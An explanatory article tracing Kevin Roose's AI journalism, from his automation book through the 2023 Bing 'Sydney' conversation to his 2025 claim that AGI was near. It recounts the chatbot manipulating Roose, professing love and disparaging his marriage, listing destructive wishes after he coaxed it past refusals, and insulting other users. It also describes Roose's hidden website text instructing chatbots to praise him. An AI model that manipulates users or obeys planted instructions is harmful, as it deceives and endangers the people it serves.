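# Kevin Roose's AI journalism, from the Bing "Sydney" conversation to the prediction that AGI is near

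## What did Roose think about AI before February 2023?

Kevin Roose is an American journalist who wrote about technology for The New York Times from 2017 to 2026. He is known largely for two columns about artificial intelligence. In February 2023 he described a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and left him "deeply unsettled". In March 2025 he wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was probably close. He defined AGI as an AI system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, though others define it differently.

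By February 2023, Roose had been writing about AI for years and had already changed his mind about it more than once. That history complicates a simple account of how he got from the Sydney column to the AGI column, in which a chatbot frightened him and he came to share the views of the people who build chatbots.

### From Wall Street to YouTube

In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell post of June 2026, Roose recalls starting at The New York Times in 2011, "horribly underqualified", to cover Wall Street for DealBook, its financial news section. He left for New York magazine and then the media company Fusion, and returned to the Times in June 2017. *Roose joining New York Times as biz columnist* (Roush, 2017) printed the editor's announcement, which gave the new column's subject as the intersection of business, tech and power and did not mention AI.

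When he did write about AI, he wrote about software people were already using. For a March 2018 column, he tried out on himself the tools that make what are now called deepfakes, videos that put one person's face on another person's body. USC ICT's *Here Come the Fake Videos, Too* (2018) excerpts the column. Two years later he hosted *Rabbit Hole*, an eight-part Times podcast on internet radicalization, which followed a young man whom YouTube's recommendations had drawn into extremist politics.

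In March 2021, on the public radio program Fresh Air's *The Age Of Automation Is Now*, Roose explained how YouTube's recommendation algorithm promoted extreme content. YouTube had set the algorithm the goal of maximizing the time people spent watching. Conspiracy theories and more extreme versions of what viewers already believed served that goal well, and Roose said about 70 percent of viewing time came from recommendations. YouTube disputed that it was radicalizing people in large numbers, though it had changed the algorithm considerably. Roose said these algorithms "have no idea what they're recommending" and attributed the problem to the goal the company had given them.

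### Boring bots

Roose published *Futureproof*, his book about automation, the same month. He had begun his research assuming that the biggest risk would come from machines becoming smarter than people, as in science fiction. By the end, he was more worried, at least in the near term, about what he called boring bots, cheap programs that process invoices, check tax forms and forecast sales. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *Futureproof Quotes*, he wrote, "We worry about Skynet, not spreadsheets." Skynet is the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

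Roose (2021) presented the evidence in *The Robots Are Coming for Phil in Accounting*, a Times piece adapted from the book. Nearly eight in ten executives in a Deloitte survey had already adopted some of this software. An analyst at Forrester Research told him that a company could build a bot for $10,000 a year and "take out two to four humans". Researchers at Stanford and the Brookings Institution had compared the wording of job listings and AI patents, and found that workers with at least a bachelor's degree were nearly four times as exposed to AI as those with only a high school degree. Roose also cited the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo on "so-so automation", which is technology just good enough to replace a worker but not good enough to make the company much more productive or create new jobs. Self-checkout machines are the usual example.

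Roose therefore advised people to move toward work that is surprising, social or scarce, because he thought machines were bad at all of it. A computer could win at chess, he argued, but it would fail miserably with a kindergarten class. He was just as confident about social work, writing that "AI just isn't very good at tapping into our social desires" about two years before his conversation with Bing. The strategy+business review of the book, *Battling the bots* (2021), described some of the advice as "given by the privileged and delivered to the fortunate", since many workers cannot choose to slow down.

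Besides jobs, Roose was equally concerned with algorithms that steer what people buy, watch and believe, and with others that decide who gets public benefits. This concern continued from *Rabbit Hole*. He wondered how many of his own preferences "had been put there by machines".

On a scale from 1 (no worry) to 10 (a conviction that an AI-driven apocalypse was coming), Roose put himself at "a 2 or a 3" about the technology and "an 8.5 or a 9" about the people in charge of it, according to the same review. He was also wary of forecasts, from believers and doubters alike. In *Futureproof*, he quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who reportedly said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years off, and a mathematician who in 1962 saw no prospect of computers changing the field of translation.

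### The column of August 2022

An image generator began to change Roose's view of AI. In an interview that TED (2022) published on 11 July, he said that illustrators had looked at DALL-E, a program from the company OpenAI that turns written descriptions into images, and realized they were not safe. He thought that people who work in words, art and music had comfortably but wrongly assumed that automation would affect others and not them.

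Six weeks later, on 24 August, Roose made the larger case in *We Need to Talk About How Good A.I. Is Getting*. It opens with DALL-E 2, an improved version of DALL-E that he had been playing with for days. The program starts with random pixels and refines them repeatedly until they match the description. Its images were four times as detailed as those of the original, which was only a year older.

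His second example came from biology. In 2017 the big story in AI had been AlphaGo, a system that Google's DeepMind laboratory built to play the board game Go. Roose now called it a "fun party trick". Its descendant, AlphaFold, could predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. By the summer of 2022 DeepMind had predictions for nearly all of the 200 million proteins known to science. This was the strongest example in the column, because the predictions were useful whether or not anyone was charmed by them.

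Roose then turned to text and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. People were using it to write screenplays and marketing emails, and Roose had used it to write a book review for the Times. He doubted his editors would have noticed if he had not told them. As he had explained in the TED interview, the software produced seven or eight serviceable paragraphs about a book it had not read, which is good evidence that it could write fluently but rather poor evidence of understanding. He also brought up Blake Lemoine, the engineer Google had fired after he claimed that its language model LaMDA was sentient. Roose set aside the question of sentience and made the weaker claim that such models were becoming "eerily good" at humanlike conversation.

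The only forecast in the piece came from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She studied AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause serious harm, from manipulating users to acting dangerously on their own. In 2020 she had put the chance of "transformational A.I." by 2036 at 15 percent. Roose reported that she had since raised it to 35 percent, citing the rapid improvement of systems like GPT-3. Her timeline, the field's term for an estimate of when a given level of AI will arrive, had shortened sharply in two years, though she still thought it more likely than not that transformational A.I. would not arrive by 2036. The term refers to large-scale economic and social change, such as the end of most white-collar knowledge jobs, whereas AGI refers to what a system can do.

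Roose offered no number of his own. He described sceptics who thought these models were parrots and true AGI was decades away, and optimists who wanted progress to go even faster, then wrote, "I'm not asking you to take a side in this debate." He took no side himself, but he gave the sceptics a paragraph and the evidence of progress most of the column, and added that many experts now thought major changes were "right around the corner". He also argued that the subject would matter even if the sceptics were right, because the systems of 2022 were already good enough to fill the internet with synthetic pictures and text, and to help propagandists.

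He ended with three requests. He wanted regulators and politicians to learn how the technology worked, and companies to explain what they were building without playing down the risks; if they would not, their engineers should go around their bosses to policymakers and journalists. He wanted the press to explain AI better. In the first of these he added a warning. Officials did not need to start "stoking fears of an A.I. apocalypse, Andrew Yang-style", a dig at the 2020 presidential candidate who had campaigned on job losses from automation. (Yang had supplied a blurb for Roose's *Futureproof* (2021).)

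In his request to the press, Roose included himself among the journalists guilty of panicky "The robots are coming!" headlines, and the passage links to his own article about Phil in Accounting, which begins with those words. He also complained that people think about AI too narrowly when they ask whether it will take their job, which had been the central question of his book *Futureproof* seventeen months earlier. He now wanted readers to look at what AI systems could do in general, so his subject had changed since the book more than his level of alarm.

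### Karpf's objection

Dave Karpf, a scholar of the internet and politics, responded to the column in his newsletter the same day. He agreed with more of it than his tone suggests. He thought all three requests were "basically all right" in substance and that the breakthroughs in language models were real. He objected to the sense of speed and inevitability around them, which he traced to OpenAI's marketing.

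Most of his essay therefore criticises Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, instead. In a 2021 manifesto called "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman had predicted that AI would make housing, health care and education cheap by removing the cost of labour. Karpf replied that labour is not what makes those things expensive. Zoning rules and inequality drive up the price of housing, and tuition had kept rising while professors' pay had not. He also argued that institutions absorb new technology slowly and on their own terms, as copyright law had done with the internet. He guessed that in 20 to 30 years many industries would have fitted narrow AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, into their existing arrangements.

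The useful part of Karpf's criticism of Roose is a warning about "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that accepts everything a technology's promoters claim for it in order to warn that the technology is terrible. A columnist who relays industry expectations of imminent upheaval and then asks for vigilance runs that risk. But Karpf did not address AlphaFold, the column's best evidence, or Cotra's estimate, its only forecast. He also overreached when he wrote that GPT-3's "sole use-case" was as fodder for think-pieces. Roose had pointed to more than a million sign-ups for Copilot, a tool that finishes programmers' code, and Karpf conceded later in his piece that Copilot might soon handle a lot of entry-level coding.

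### ChatGPT

Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on an upgraded GPT-3. By then Roose had a weekly podcast, *Hard Fork*, launched that October. In his column *The brilliance and weirdness of ChatGPT*, Roose (2022) called the chatbot "quite simply" the best of its kind. ISPR's *ChatGPT, the best AI chatbot ever released to the general public* (2022), whose title echoes that verdict, dates the column 5 December 2022.

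The rest of the column, which the NZ Herald reprinted, is more careful than that. Roose explained that ChatGPT makes probabilistic guesses about which bits of text belong together, and so gets even simple sums wrong. Moderators at Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, had temporarily banned answers written with it. He found it hard to get a strong opinion out of the program, which he called a moderate by design. Users had found ways around its safety rules, but he expected future releases to close the loopholes. He said it could be the beginning of the end of white-collar work or a nifty tool for students and customer service departments, and did not choose between the two. He ended the column with "We are not ready," after noting that OpenAI had a better model on the way.

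He was more willing to commit himself in conversation. In Crooked Media's podcast episode *Reading the GPT Leaves* (16 December 2022), the host Brian Beutler asked whether the world needed general AI when narrow tools might do. Roose answered that the larger and more general language models worked better, which he called an empirical finding. He said that whether the risks outweighed the benefits was a subjective judgement. He told listeners to take seriously the possibility that progress would continue at the same pace or accelerate, and to extrapolate from there. People were sneering that ChatGPT's essays would only earn a B-minus in college, but Roose thought it was more significant that something so new could earn that grade.

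He also admitted he had been wrong to think that manual jobs would be automated before creative ones. He was being a little hard on himself, since strategy+business had noted that *Futureproof* already rated clothes design as easier to automate than stacking shelves.

On 19 January 2023, less than a month before his conversation with Bing, Roose explained ChatGPT to radio listeners in WNYC's *What ChatGPT Says About Our Future with AI* (2023). By then he believed that AI was improving fast, that his own profession was at risk and that the public was unprepared, but he had not said that AGI was near. He knew the argument that a rogue AI might end civilization, and told Beutler that serious philosophers and researchers held it, but he reported it as one of several views. Asked whether he worried about a robot apocalypse, he said "Sure", but added that it "doesn't keep me up at night". The dangers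 he described in detail almost always came from people using AI, such as propagandists generating text or executives trying to cut payroll.

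## What happened in the Sydney conversation, and what did it change?

A week before the Sydney column, Roose was recommending Bing. Microsoft had just rebuilt the search engine around OpenAI's technology, and he was one of the reviewers with early access. In a column that beSpacific lists as "Bing (Yes, Bing) Just Made Search Interesting Again", he said he was making Bing his default search engine in place of Google. Newser's *Reviewers Are Stunned at How Good Bing Is* (2023), a roundup dated 9 February, quotes his view that "fixating on the areas where these tools fall short" would mean missing what they got right. He later told Rufus Griscom, host of the podcast The Next Big Idea, that he had asked Bing which electric bikes would fit in the trunk of his car, and that no search engine had answered that for him before.

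Those tests used Bing for search. The new version also had a chat window for open-ended conversation. Roose told Derek Thompson on the podcast Plain English that he turned to it after seeing other users' screenshots of strange replies.

### The conversation

On the evening of 14 February 2023, after a Valentine's Day dinner with his wife, Roose chatted with the chatbot for about two hours, sending 61 messages. Two days later, he described the exchange in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), a column the Times published with the full transcript.

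Roose started by asking the chatbot about its rules. It said its internal code name was confidential, but when he guessed "Sydney", which the press had already reported, it answered "How did you know that?", confirming the name. It declined to show him its operating instructions and wrote that there were no rules it wished it could change. For a while the conversation was bland. When Roose asked what ability it would like to have, it said it wanted to see images, starting with the Northern Lights.

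In his fifteenth message, Roose brought up the "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the personality that people repress. The chatbot summarized the idea from a web search and wrote that it was "just a chat mode" and probably had nothing to hide, though perhaps its shadow self was the part that wished it could change its rules. Roose asked it to tap into that feeling and to be "as unfiltered as possible". Its reply opened with the disclaimer "this is not the real me", which Roose left out of the column, and included the most quoted passage of the night, about being tired of its rules and wanting to be free, powerful and alive.

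Next Roose asked what destructive act might appeal to the shadow self. The chatbot wrote a list that included hacking and propaganda, but the list vanished and was replaced by a stock message about not knowing how to discuss the topic. Roose asked again hypothetically and assured the chatbot that answering would break no rules. It listed six items, from wiping Bing's databases to manipulating users into illegal or dangerous acts. When he asked whether the shadow self wanted something darker, the chatbot gave an answer that included making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, which a safety filter deleted. The filter intervened a third time later, when he asked how the chatbot would hack into any system on the internet.

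After the second deletion, the chatbot asked to change the subject. Roose urged it, "as a friend", to keep going. It called him pushy and manipulative and asked him to end the conversation, and he apologized. They moved on to its favorite employees at Microsoft and OpenAI. It named Alice, Bob and Carol, and gave surnames when asked. When Roose said he could not find them on the companies' websites, it wrote that these were not their real names. Roose suggested that its makers were probably scared it would become too powerful and betray them.

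About an hour in, the chatbot ended a message by asking whether Roose believed, trusted and liked it. He typed, "i trust you and i like you!" It asked if it could tell him a secret, and he told it to go ahead. In reply to his forty-fourth message, it said it was really Sydney and was in love with him.

Roose asked why, then whether the chatbot told many people this, then whether it had an ulterior motive. He then tried four times to change the subject, by asking about its new responsibilities in a search engine, asking directly for a new topic, suggesting movies, and asking which programming languages it knew. It listed Python, C++ and Java, then lamented that it did not know the language of love. When he said he was married, it replied that he did not love his spouse. When he said he and his wife had just had a lovely dinner, it called the dinner boring. Roose wrote in his column that it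 tried to convince him to leave his wife. That paraphrase is fair because, although the chatbot never told him outright to leave her, it said in several messages that his marriage was unhappy and that he needed to be with it.

Finally, Roose asked for help buying a rake. The chatbot searched the web and gave sensible advice about handles, materials and types of lawn debris. It then asked if he wanted to talk about something else. He answered, "no, but i get the feeling you do", and the chatbot returned to the subject of love one last time.

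### What Roose claimed and what he denied

Roose spent much of the column making concessions. He wrote that Sydney was not sentient and could not do any of the destructive things it had described. He admitted that he had pushed it out of its comfort zone, and that most people would use Bing for homework and shopping. He recalled rolling his eyes at Blake Lemoine's claims about LaMDA. He also offered two of the explanations that critics would soon use against him. The model might have been drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human, or his own questions about dark fantasies might have made an unhinged answer more likely.

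His positive claims were narrower. He withdrew his endorsement of Bing, which he now thought was "not ready for human contact" in its current form. He also no longer believed that the biggest problem with these models was their tendency to get facts wrong. He worried that they would learn to influence users, sometimes persuading them to act in harmful ways, and that they might "perhaps eventually" become able to carry out dangerous acts themselves. (He had played down factual errors the week before too, but then it was because they distracted people from how good the product was.)

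Roose had worried about manipulation since *Rabbit Hole*, but a program that could argue and flatter might steer people more effectively than recommendations did. He told Griscom he was imagining such a chatbot egging on someone lonely, depressed or prone to violence. His fear that the AI itself might act dangerously was a bigger departure from what he had been saying in January.

Roose gave no date for AGI and did not use the term in his column, though it appears in the transcript, where the chatbot praises Sam Altman of OpenAI for pursuing it. He ended the column with a "foreboding feeling that A.I. had crossed a threshold", but he presented this as how he had felt on Tuesday night, and he had just explained why the feeling was not evidence of a mind.

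The following month he told Griscom that the episode was "one of the biggest changes of opinion I've had in my career". Sydney changed his mind about what could go wrong with AI, not about AGI. In the same interview he doubted that AGI was the threshold many people took it to be. He did not expect it to arrive overnight. He expected AI to overtake people in one domain after another, as it had in chess, and he gave no timeline. He had thought AI was improving quickly since at least his August 2022 column.

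### Microsoft's response

Roose took the conversation to Microsoft before he published, and he told Thompson that the company was clearly surprised. Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, called the chat "part of the learning process" and said that nobody could have discovered such things in the lab. He did not know why the chatbot had written about dark desires or love, but he said the length and range of the conversation may have contributed. In general, he said, the further a user teases a model "down a hallucinatory path", the further it gets from reality.

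In *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about the first week of testing, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies in the wrong tone. Microsoft said long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions. The transcript does show repetition, since nearly every message from Bing after its declaration of love ends with the same three questions about belief, trust and liking. Reflected tone explains the second hour less well, because Roose's question about programming languages had nothing romantic in it.

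In a follow-up post, Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, counting a question and its reply as one turn. It said only about 1 percent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Under the new limit, Roose's session would have ended when he asked to see the rules, ten messages before he mentioned Jung. Limiting the length of chats keeps people away from the behavior but doesn't explain it. Bing also began declining to answer questions about its feelings. Some users were annoyed, and the company soon raised the limits to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

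### Who had seen it before

Microsoft had less reason to be surprised than Scott's remarks suggest. The Fortune article *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) reported on a complaint that Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT came out. Gupta wrote that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had turned rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. According to the complaint, when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was an old code name for a chat feature it had begun testing in India in late 2020.

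Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* quotes a tweet in which someone on the Microsoft team said those earlier tests had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that the team had missed some cases.

More reports came in the days before Roose's column. In one, which Fortune (2023) covered, a user asked where the new *Avatar* film was showing. Bing insisted that it was 2022 and the film was not out yet, and when the user argued, it told him that he had "not been a good user". Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, spent about two hours drawing out alternative personalities, including one named Venom that described how it might take revenge on a student who had exposed Sydney's rules. Roose cited Thompson's account in his column and did not claim to have discovered the behavior.

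### Was the chatbot playing a part?

The most careful argument against Roose's reading came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI harms and failures. In *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, McGregor (2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising actor who must accept whatever a partner proposes and add to it, a rule known as "Yes. And...". The model continues a text that includes everything the user and the chatbot have written so far, along with hidden instructions from Microsoft. Users had already gotten Bing to reveal these instructions, which, if the leaked version is accurate, told it to be positive, entertaining and engaging.

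On this account the instructions are weaker than rules. McGregor showed this by telling ChatGPT never to reply with the words "two bits". It agreed, but when he typed "Shave and a haircut...", the first half of a familiar jingle, it answered "two bits!" He argued that Sydney's instructions gave way in the same way as Roose's opposing messages accumulated. Microsoft created Sydney, he said, and Roose "made it Sydney noir". When the filter deleted an answer, the refusal that replaced it probably became part of the script too, which would explain why the chatbot became reluctant for a few messages before Roose persuaded it to continue.

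For the first hour, the transcript supports him almost completely. Roose introduced the shadow self, asked for destructive acts and then darker ones, and raised the idea that the chatbot's makers feared betrayal. The chatbot gave him what he requested, often after trying to decline, so the lines about viruses and nuclear codes are poor evidence of what it would do unprompted.

The objection is weaker for the second hour of the conversation. Roose did ask for a secret, and he had just told the chatbot that he liked it, so his phrase "out of nowhere" is an overstatement. But he did not ask for a declaration of love or a verdict on his marriage, and he tried repeatedly to stop. McGregor's explanation for this part is thin. He wrote that such conversations appear to be common on the internet and that the earlier messages had primed Sydney to get stuck in one. He also maintained that hidden rules,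 earlier messages or the statistics of human speech online could explain every response. The last of these is so broad that it is hard to imagine a response that would count against him.

A better clue comes from Stratechery, where Thompson noted that a web search tended to turn Sydney back into Bing, apparently because the model gave most weight to its latest answer. In Roose's transcript, the request for a rake was the only change of subject that led to a web search, and the only one that worked. After the other attempts, the model still had pages of its own declarations of love to continue from. So the improv account probably applies to the second hour too, though by then the chatbot was taking its cues mostly from its own messages. The *Avatar* exchange supports this, since that user began with an ordinary question about movie times and the chatbot still became hostile.

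If Sydney was only continuing a story, its list of destructive wishes shows very little about one of Roose's two fears, that future AI systems will act on their own. His other fear, manipulation, still holds, because a program that slides into the role of a jealous lover and cannot be talked out of it can hurt a lonely user, whether or not there is any feeling or intent behind it. Roose had conceded to Griscom that a question about a shadow self was bound to get a creepy answer, but it still bothered him that Microsoft could not tell him why the rest had happened.

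### The reception

Other critics were less patient. Pirate Wires accused Roose of "making scary faces in a mirror" and ended with "It's a chat bot, Kevin." It complained that neither his tweets nor the transcript explained how the system worked, but overlooked his column, which did. It had no real explanation for the declarations of love and guessed at some kind of fail switch for troubled users. *The AI Mirror Test* (2023) reminded readers that chatbots are autocomplete tools and that mimicking speech does not make a computer sentient, but Roose had already agreed with that.

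As the podcast was ending, Newton (2026) wrote in *What was Hard Fork?* that the conversation "captivated the world and brought AI safety discussions into the mainstream", and that it also drew a fair amount of ridicule. Casey Newton was Roose's co-host and is now his business partner, so he is not a neutral judge. The conversation clearly drew wide attention. The Times put the story on its front page, and Pirate Wires counted 4.2 million impressions for a single tweet of Roose's. It is harder to show that all this attention went to AI safety rather than to the spectacle of a chatbot declaring love, and Newton offered no evidence that it did.

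Roose was also too quick to dismiss the ridicule as an early case of commentators denying that anything important was happening with large language models. That description does not fit these critics very well. Pirate Wires called some concerns about AI legitimate, and McGregor thought the new capabilities "incredible", but both objected to how Roose had gotten his material.

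## How did he come to argue that AGI was near?

Two years after the Sydney conversation, Roose wrote that he expected AGI in about 2026. His columns did not move steadily toward that view, and in early 2024 he complained that chatbots were dull. But throughout this period his work brought him into regular contact with the people building AI, partly because of what happened to his podcast.

### A podcast about crypto

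In 2021 Roose and Newton pitched the Times a podcast called "Not Gonna Make It", a taunt that crypto enthusiasts aimed at people who had not bought in. As Roose describes it, three hosts would have discussed meme stocks, the metaverse and Web3 (the plan to rebuild the internet on the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies). The Times turned it down. Then Kara Swisher left her own Times podcast, and the pair took over its feed under their second-choice name, *Hard Fork*, which is also a crypto term. Crypto was in decline by the launch in October 2022, and one of the first episodes covered the collapse of the exchange FTX.

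When ChatGPT came out a few weeks later, Roose had already written a book on AI and had sources in the industry. The hosts decided to focus "pretty much exclusively on AI". "The more we talked about AI, the more people listened," Newton writes, so they had a commercial reason as well as a journalistic one to stay with the subject.

Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google became regular guests on the show. By June 2026, Roose counted two interviews with Sam Altman of OpenAI, two with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and three with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The show also hosted teachers, doctors and academic researchers. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, says that he and Roose questioned the executives about safety from the start. A journalist who keeps interviewing the same few people can hear their estimates change, but may also come to share their sense of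 what is normal.

### Several weeks at Anthropic

A few months after the Sydney column, Anthropic invited Roose into its San Francisco headquarters while it prepared to release the chatbot Claude 2. Former OpenAI employees had founded the company in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Roose spent several weeks there and published his account on 11 July 2023, in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* (Roose, 2023).

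He had thought he might hear an optimistic account of AI's potential, but the staff were "more interested in scaring me". One employee routinely had trouble falling asleep. Another put the chance that a rogue AI would destroy humanity within a decade at 20 percent. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said some of the staff thought AGI, by which he meant systems as capable as a college-educated person, was "maybe five to 10 years away".

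Part of the reason was technical. Several of the founders had studied scaling laws, mathematical relationships that researchers use to predict how capable a model will be from the amount of data and processing power used to train it. At OpenAI they had seen models get smarter with more of both, without major changes to the design. If that continues, progress will depend largely on how much companies spend, and outsiders will be able to forecast it roughly.

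Roose endorsed little of this. Anthropic trained Claude with Constitutional AI, in which a second model checks the first against a written list of principles, and Roose wrote that he had "no clue" whether it worked. Amodei, who considered such systems dangerous, gave him three reasons for building them: safety researchers need powerful models to study, some discoveries that make models more dangerous also help make them safer, and if everyone with a conscience stayed out, only the reckless would be left. Roose found the last reason less convincing than the others and compared it to the argument that it takes a good guy to stop a bad guy. He also reported the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the danger as backdoor marketing, and quoted the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, who thought a developer who truly believed in such risks should stop building more advanced models.

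Roose found Anthropic's anxiety reassuring and decided that tech "could use a little more doomerism", since social media might have done less damage if its founders had been as obsessed with safety. But he reported Kaplan's estimate without adopting it as his own.

### A tame year

By February 2024 Roose seemed almost disappointed. In *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*, he called the year since Sydney "surprisingly tame". Chatbots had not helped anyone make novel bioweapons, but they weren't producing dazzling art or scientific breakthroughs either. Most were summarizing documents, debugging code and helping with homework, which was "certainly not the AI revolution we were promised". He had tested dozens of them, looking for some of Sydney's spark, and none came close.

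Roose partly blamed himself for chatbots losing their personality, because he thought the backlash to his Sydney column had pushed companies to strip it out. He thought the column was probably the most consequential thing he would ever write. He had heard that engineers at one company listed "don't break up Kevin Roose's marriage" as their top priority for a release. He also gave a commercial explanation: AI companies make their money from big corporate clients, who would not tolerate outbursts like Sydney's even if he had never written about one.

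Roose thought Microsoft had been right to rein Sydney in, and he did not want it back. He supported the people working to make AI safer, but he also thought companies could keep the guardrails and "unleash it a little".

Roose was mostly complaining about chatbots' personalities, which can be very boring even as the chatbots get better at mathematics. Only thirteen months later, he expected AGI in 2026, a prediction that would have been hard to guess from these complaints.

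### The insiders' dates

In June 2024 Roose reported on nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessness and secrecy. The most prominent was Daniel Kokotajlo, whose job there had included forecasting AI progress. According to the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted, Kokotajlo had predicted in a previous job that AGI might arrive in 2050. He now gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He put his "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, at 70 percent. (Roose had written about the term in a December 2023 column.)

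The suspicion about backdoor marketing does not fit Kokotajlo well. He had quit OpenAI in April and refused to sign an agreement not to disparage the company, although he stood to lose about $1.7 million in equity, most of his net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back vested equity and would not do so. Someone prepared to give up that much probably believes what he is saying. His forecast could still be wrong, and he could change it again, having moved it from 2050 to 2027 within a few years.

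Kokotajlo also said he had been told that Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned that Bing was acting strangely. Microsoft disputed this and said the tests used no OpenAI models. Roose wrote the piece as a news report and gave no opinion on Kokotajlo's date or 70 percent estimate.

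In August 2024 Roose wrote about Sydney again. Readers had been sending him screenshots of chatbots that turned hostile when his name came up. An extract on Longreads describes how a version of Meta's Llama 3 model ended a long rant about him with "I hate Kevin Roose." He theorized that the models had come to link him with Sydney's disappearance and therefore "saw me as a threat". The association alone is probably enough to explain the hostility, since a model trained on many articles that cast Roose as Sydney's enemy can produce similar text without seeing anyone as a threat.

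Roose then tried to repair his reputation by adding invisible white text to his website that told AI models to portray him favorably. Within days chatbots were praising him, according to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*. The writer Rohit Bhargava quotes him from the same column as "optimistic overall about AI's potential". The experiment poses a problem for the view that these systems are close to human level, because few people would change their opinion of a man after reading hidden instructions on his website. Roose did not discuss the experiment when he argued the following March that AGI was near.

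### The column of 14 March 2025

"Powerful A.I. Is Coming. We're Not Ready." opens with eight statements of belief. The Oman Observer ran the piece in full under the title *AI will soon be smarter than humans*.

Roose believed that AI had started to surpass people in several domains, such as math, coding and medical diagnosis, and that companies would very soon claim to have built AGI. He thought arguments over whether it was "real" AGI mostly wouldn't matter, because people would be "losing our monopoly on human-level intelligence". He expected powerful AI to generate trillions of dollars over the next decade and to shift political and military power toward the countries that control it. He believed that most people and institutions were unprepared even for existing systems, and that no government had a realistic plan. He wrote that hardened skeptics were wrong and gave people a false sense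 of security. He thought it might be too early to say whether AGI would be great or terrible, and that it raised questions nobody could yet answer, but that people should start preparing now.

The column makes two predictions about timing that are easy to confuse. The more prominent one is that at least one company would "claim they've created" AGI, "probably in 2026 or 2027", though Roose thought it could happen before the end of 2025. A company could make that claim without having built AGI, and it might have commercial reasons to do so. His other prediction, that the human monopoly on intelligence would end, partly addresses this problem because it doesn't depend on what companies say. However, it is much vaguer than his definition of AGI, and he had already said that disputes over the definition would hardly matter, so it is difficult to say what would have counted against him if a company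 announced AGI and most experts disagreed.

In an aside near the end of the column, Roose wrote that people should start preparing now even if AGI came "a decade later than I expect", that is, "in 2036, rather than 2026". Read literally, this means he expected AGI in 2026. He attached no probability to the date, and he may have picked it partly because it makes a round decade. He also said that he and many others could be wrong about their timelines if energy or chips ran short, or if AGI needed further breakthroughs. Still, even a casual date was a real commitment, since he had offered none of his own in August 2022. On his website, he describes what is apparently this column more cautiously, saying it is about why "the possibility of transformative AI" deserves to be taken seriously.

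He said he had once scoffed at these ideas. By his own account, he changed his mind because he talked to engineers, investors and researchers and saw how much the models had improved.

### What the insiders could know

His first argument was that the people closest to the technology tend to be the most worried about how fast it is improving, which he found unusual. When he covered social media in 2010, nobody inside Twitter or Pinterest was warning that their apps might cause social chaos, and Facebook wasn't testing whether its product could help someone build a bioweapon. AI companies were running such tests and studying whether their models might scheme or deceive.

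The contrast is good evidence that the alarm is more than the usual startup boasting, but weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. By Roose's own account, people inside social media companies failed to foresee what their products would do, so working close to a technology doesn't guarantee seeing where it leads. People who think AGI is near also have more reason to join an AI company, which may explain why the belief is common there. Kaplan had told Roose that many of his colleagues arrived skeptical of the long-term dangers and changed their minds when they saw how capable the systems were, which counts against that explanation. But Roose had also reported that many of Anthropic's early hires were effective altruists, members of a movement that uses reasoning and data to work out how to do the most good. Effective altruists were among the first to worry about AI wiping out humanity.

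Roose's date of 2026 was at the early end of what his sources had said. Altman had written only that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view". Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, which means 2028 at the earliest. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI, described a near-consensus that AGI would probably arrive this decade, which leaves room for 2029. Only Amodei's estimate fit 2026 well. He told Roose in February 2025 that the world was a year or two from having a very large number of AI systems "much smarter than humans at almost everything". Shortly before the column, he had returned to Hard Fork to discuss his hopes and fears for the next two years, in the episode *Anthropic’s C.E.O. Dario Amodei on Surviving the A.I. Endgame*.

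He acknowledged that executives profit from hype, so he pointed to people outside the companies, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential researchers in the field, and Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden administration's top AI expert. He wrote that they were "saying similar things", but he gave no dates for their predictions. Their agreement is a good reason to take short timelines seriously, as Roose put it, but it does not establish a particular year. Roose did not mention Marvin Minsky's old forecast of three to eight years, which he had quoted in *Futureproof*, although Hassabis was now giving a fairly similar one.

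### What the models could do

Roose's second argument, that the models were improving quickly, was stronger. In 2022 the best models struggled with basic arithmetic. Companies had since built much larger models and developed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Developers train these with reinforcement learning, which rewards a system when its attempts succeed. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition math problems, OpenAI's standard model GPT-4o scored 9 percent. Its reasoning model o1, released several months later, scored 74 percent.

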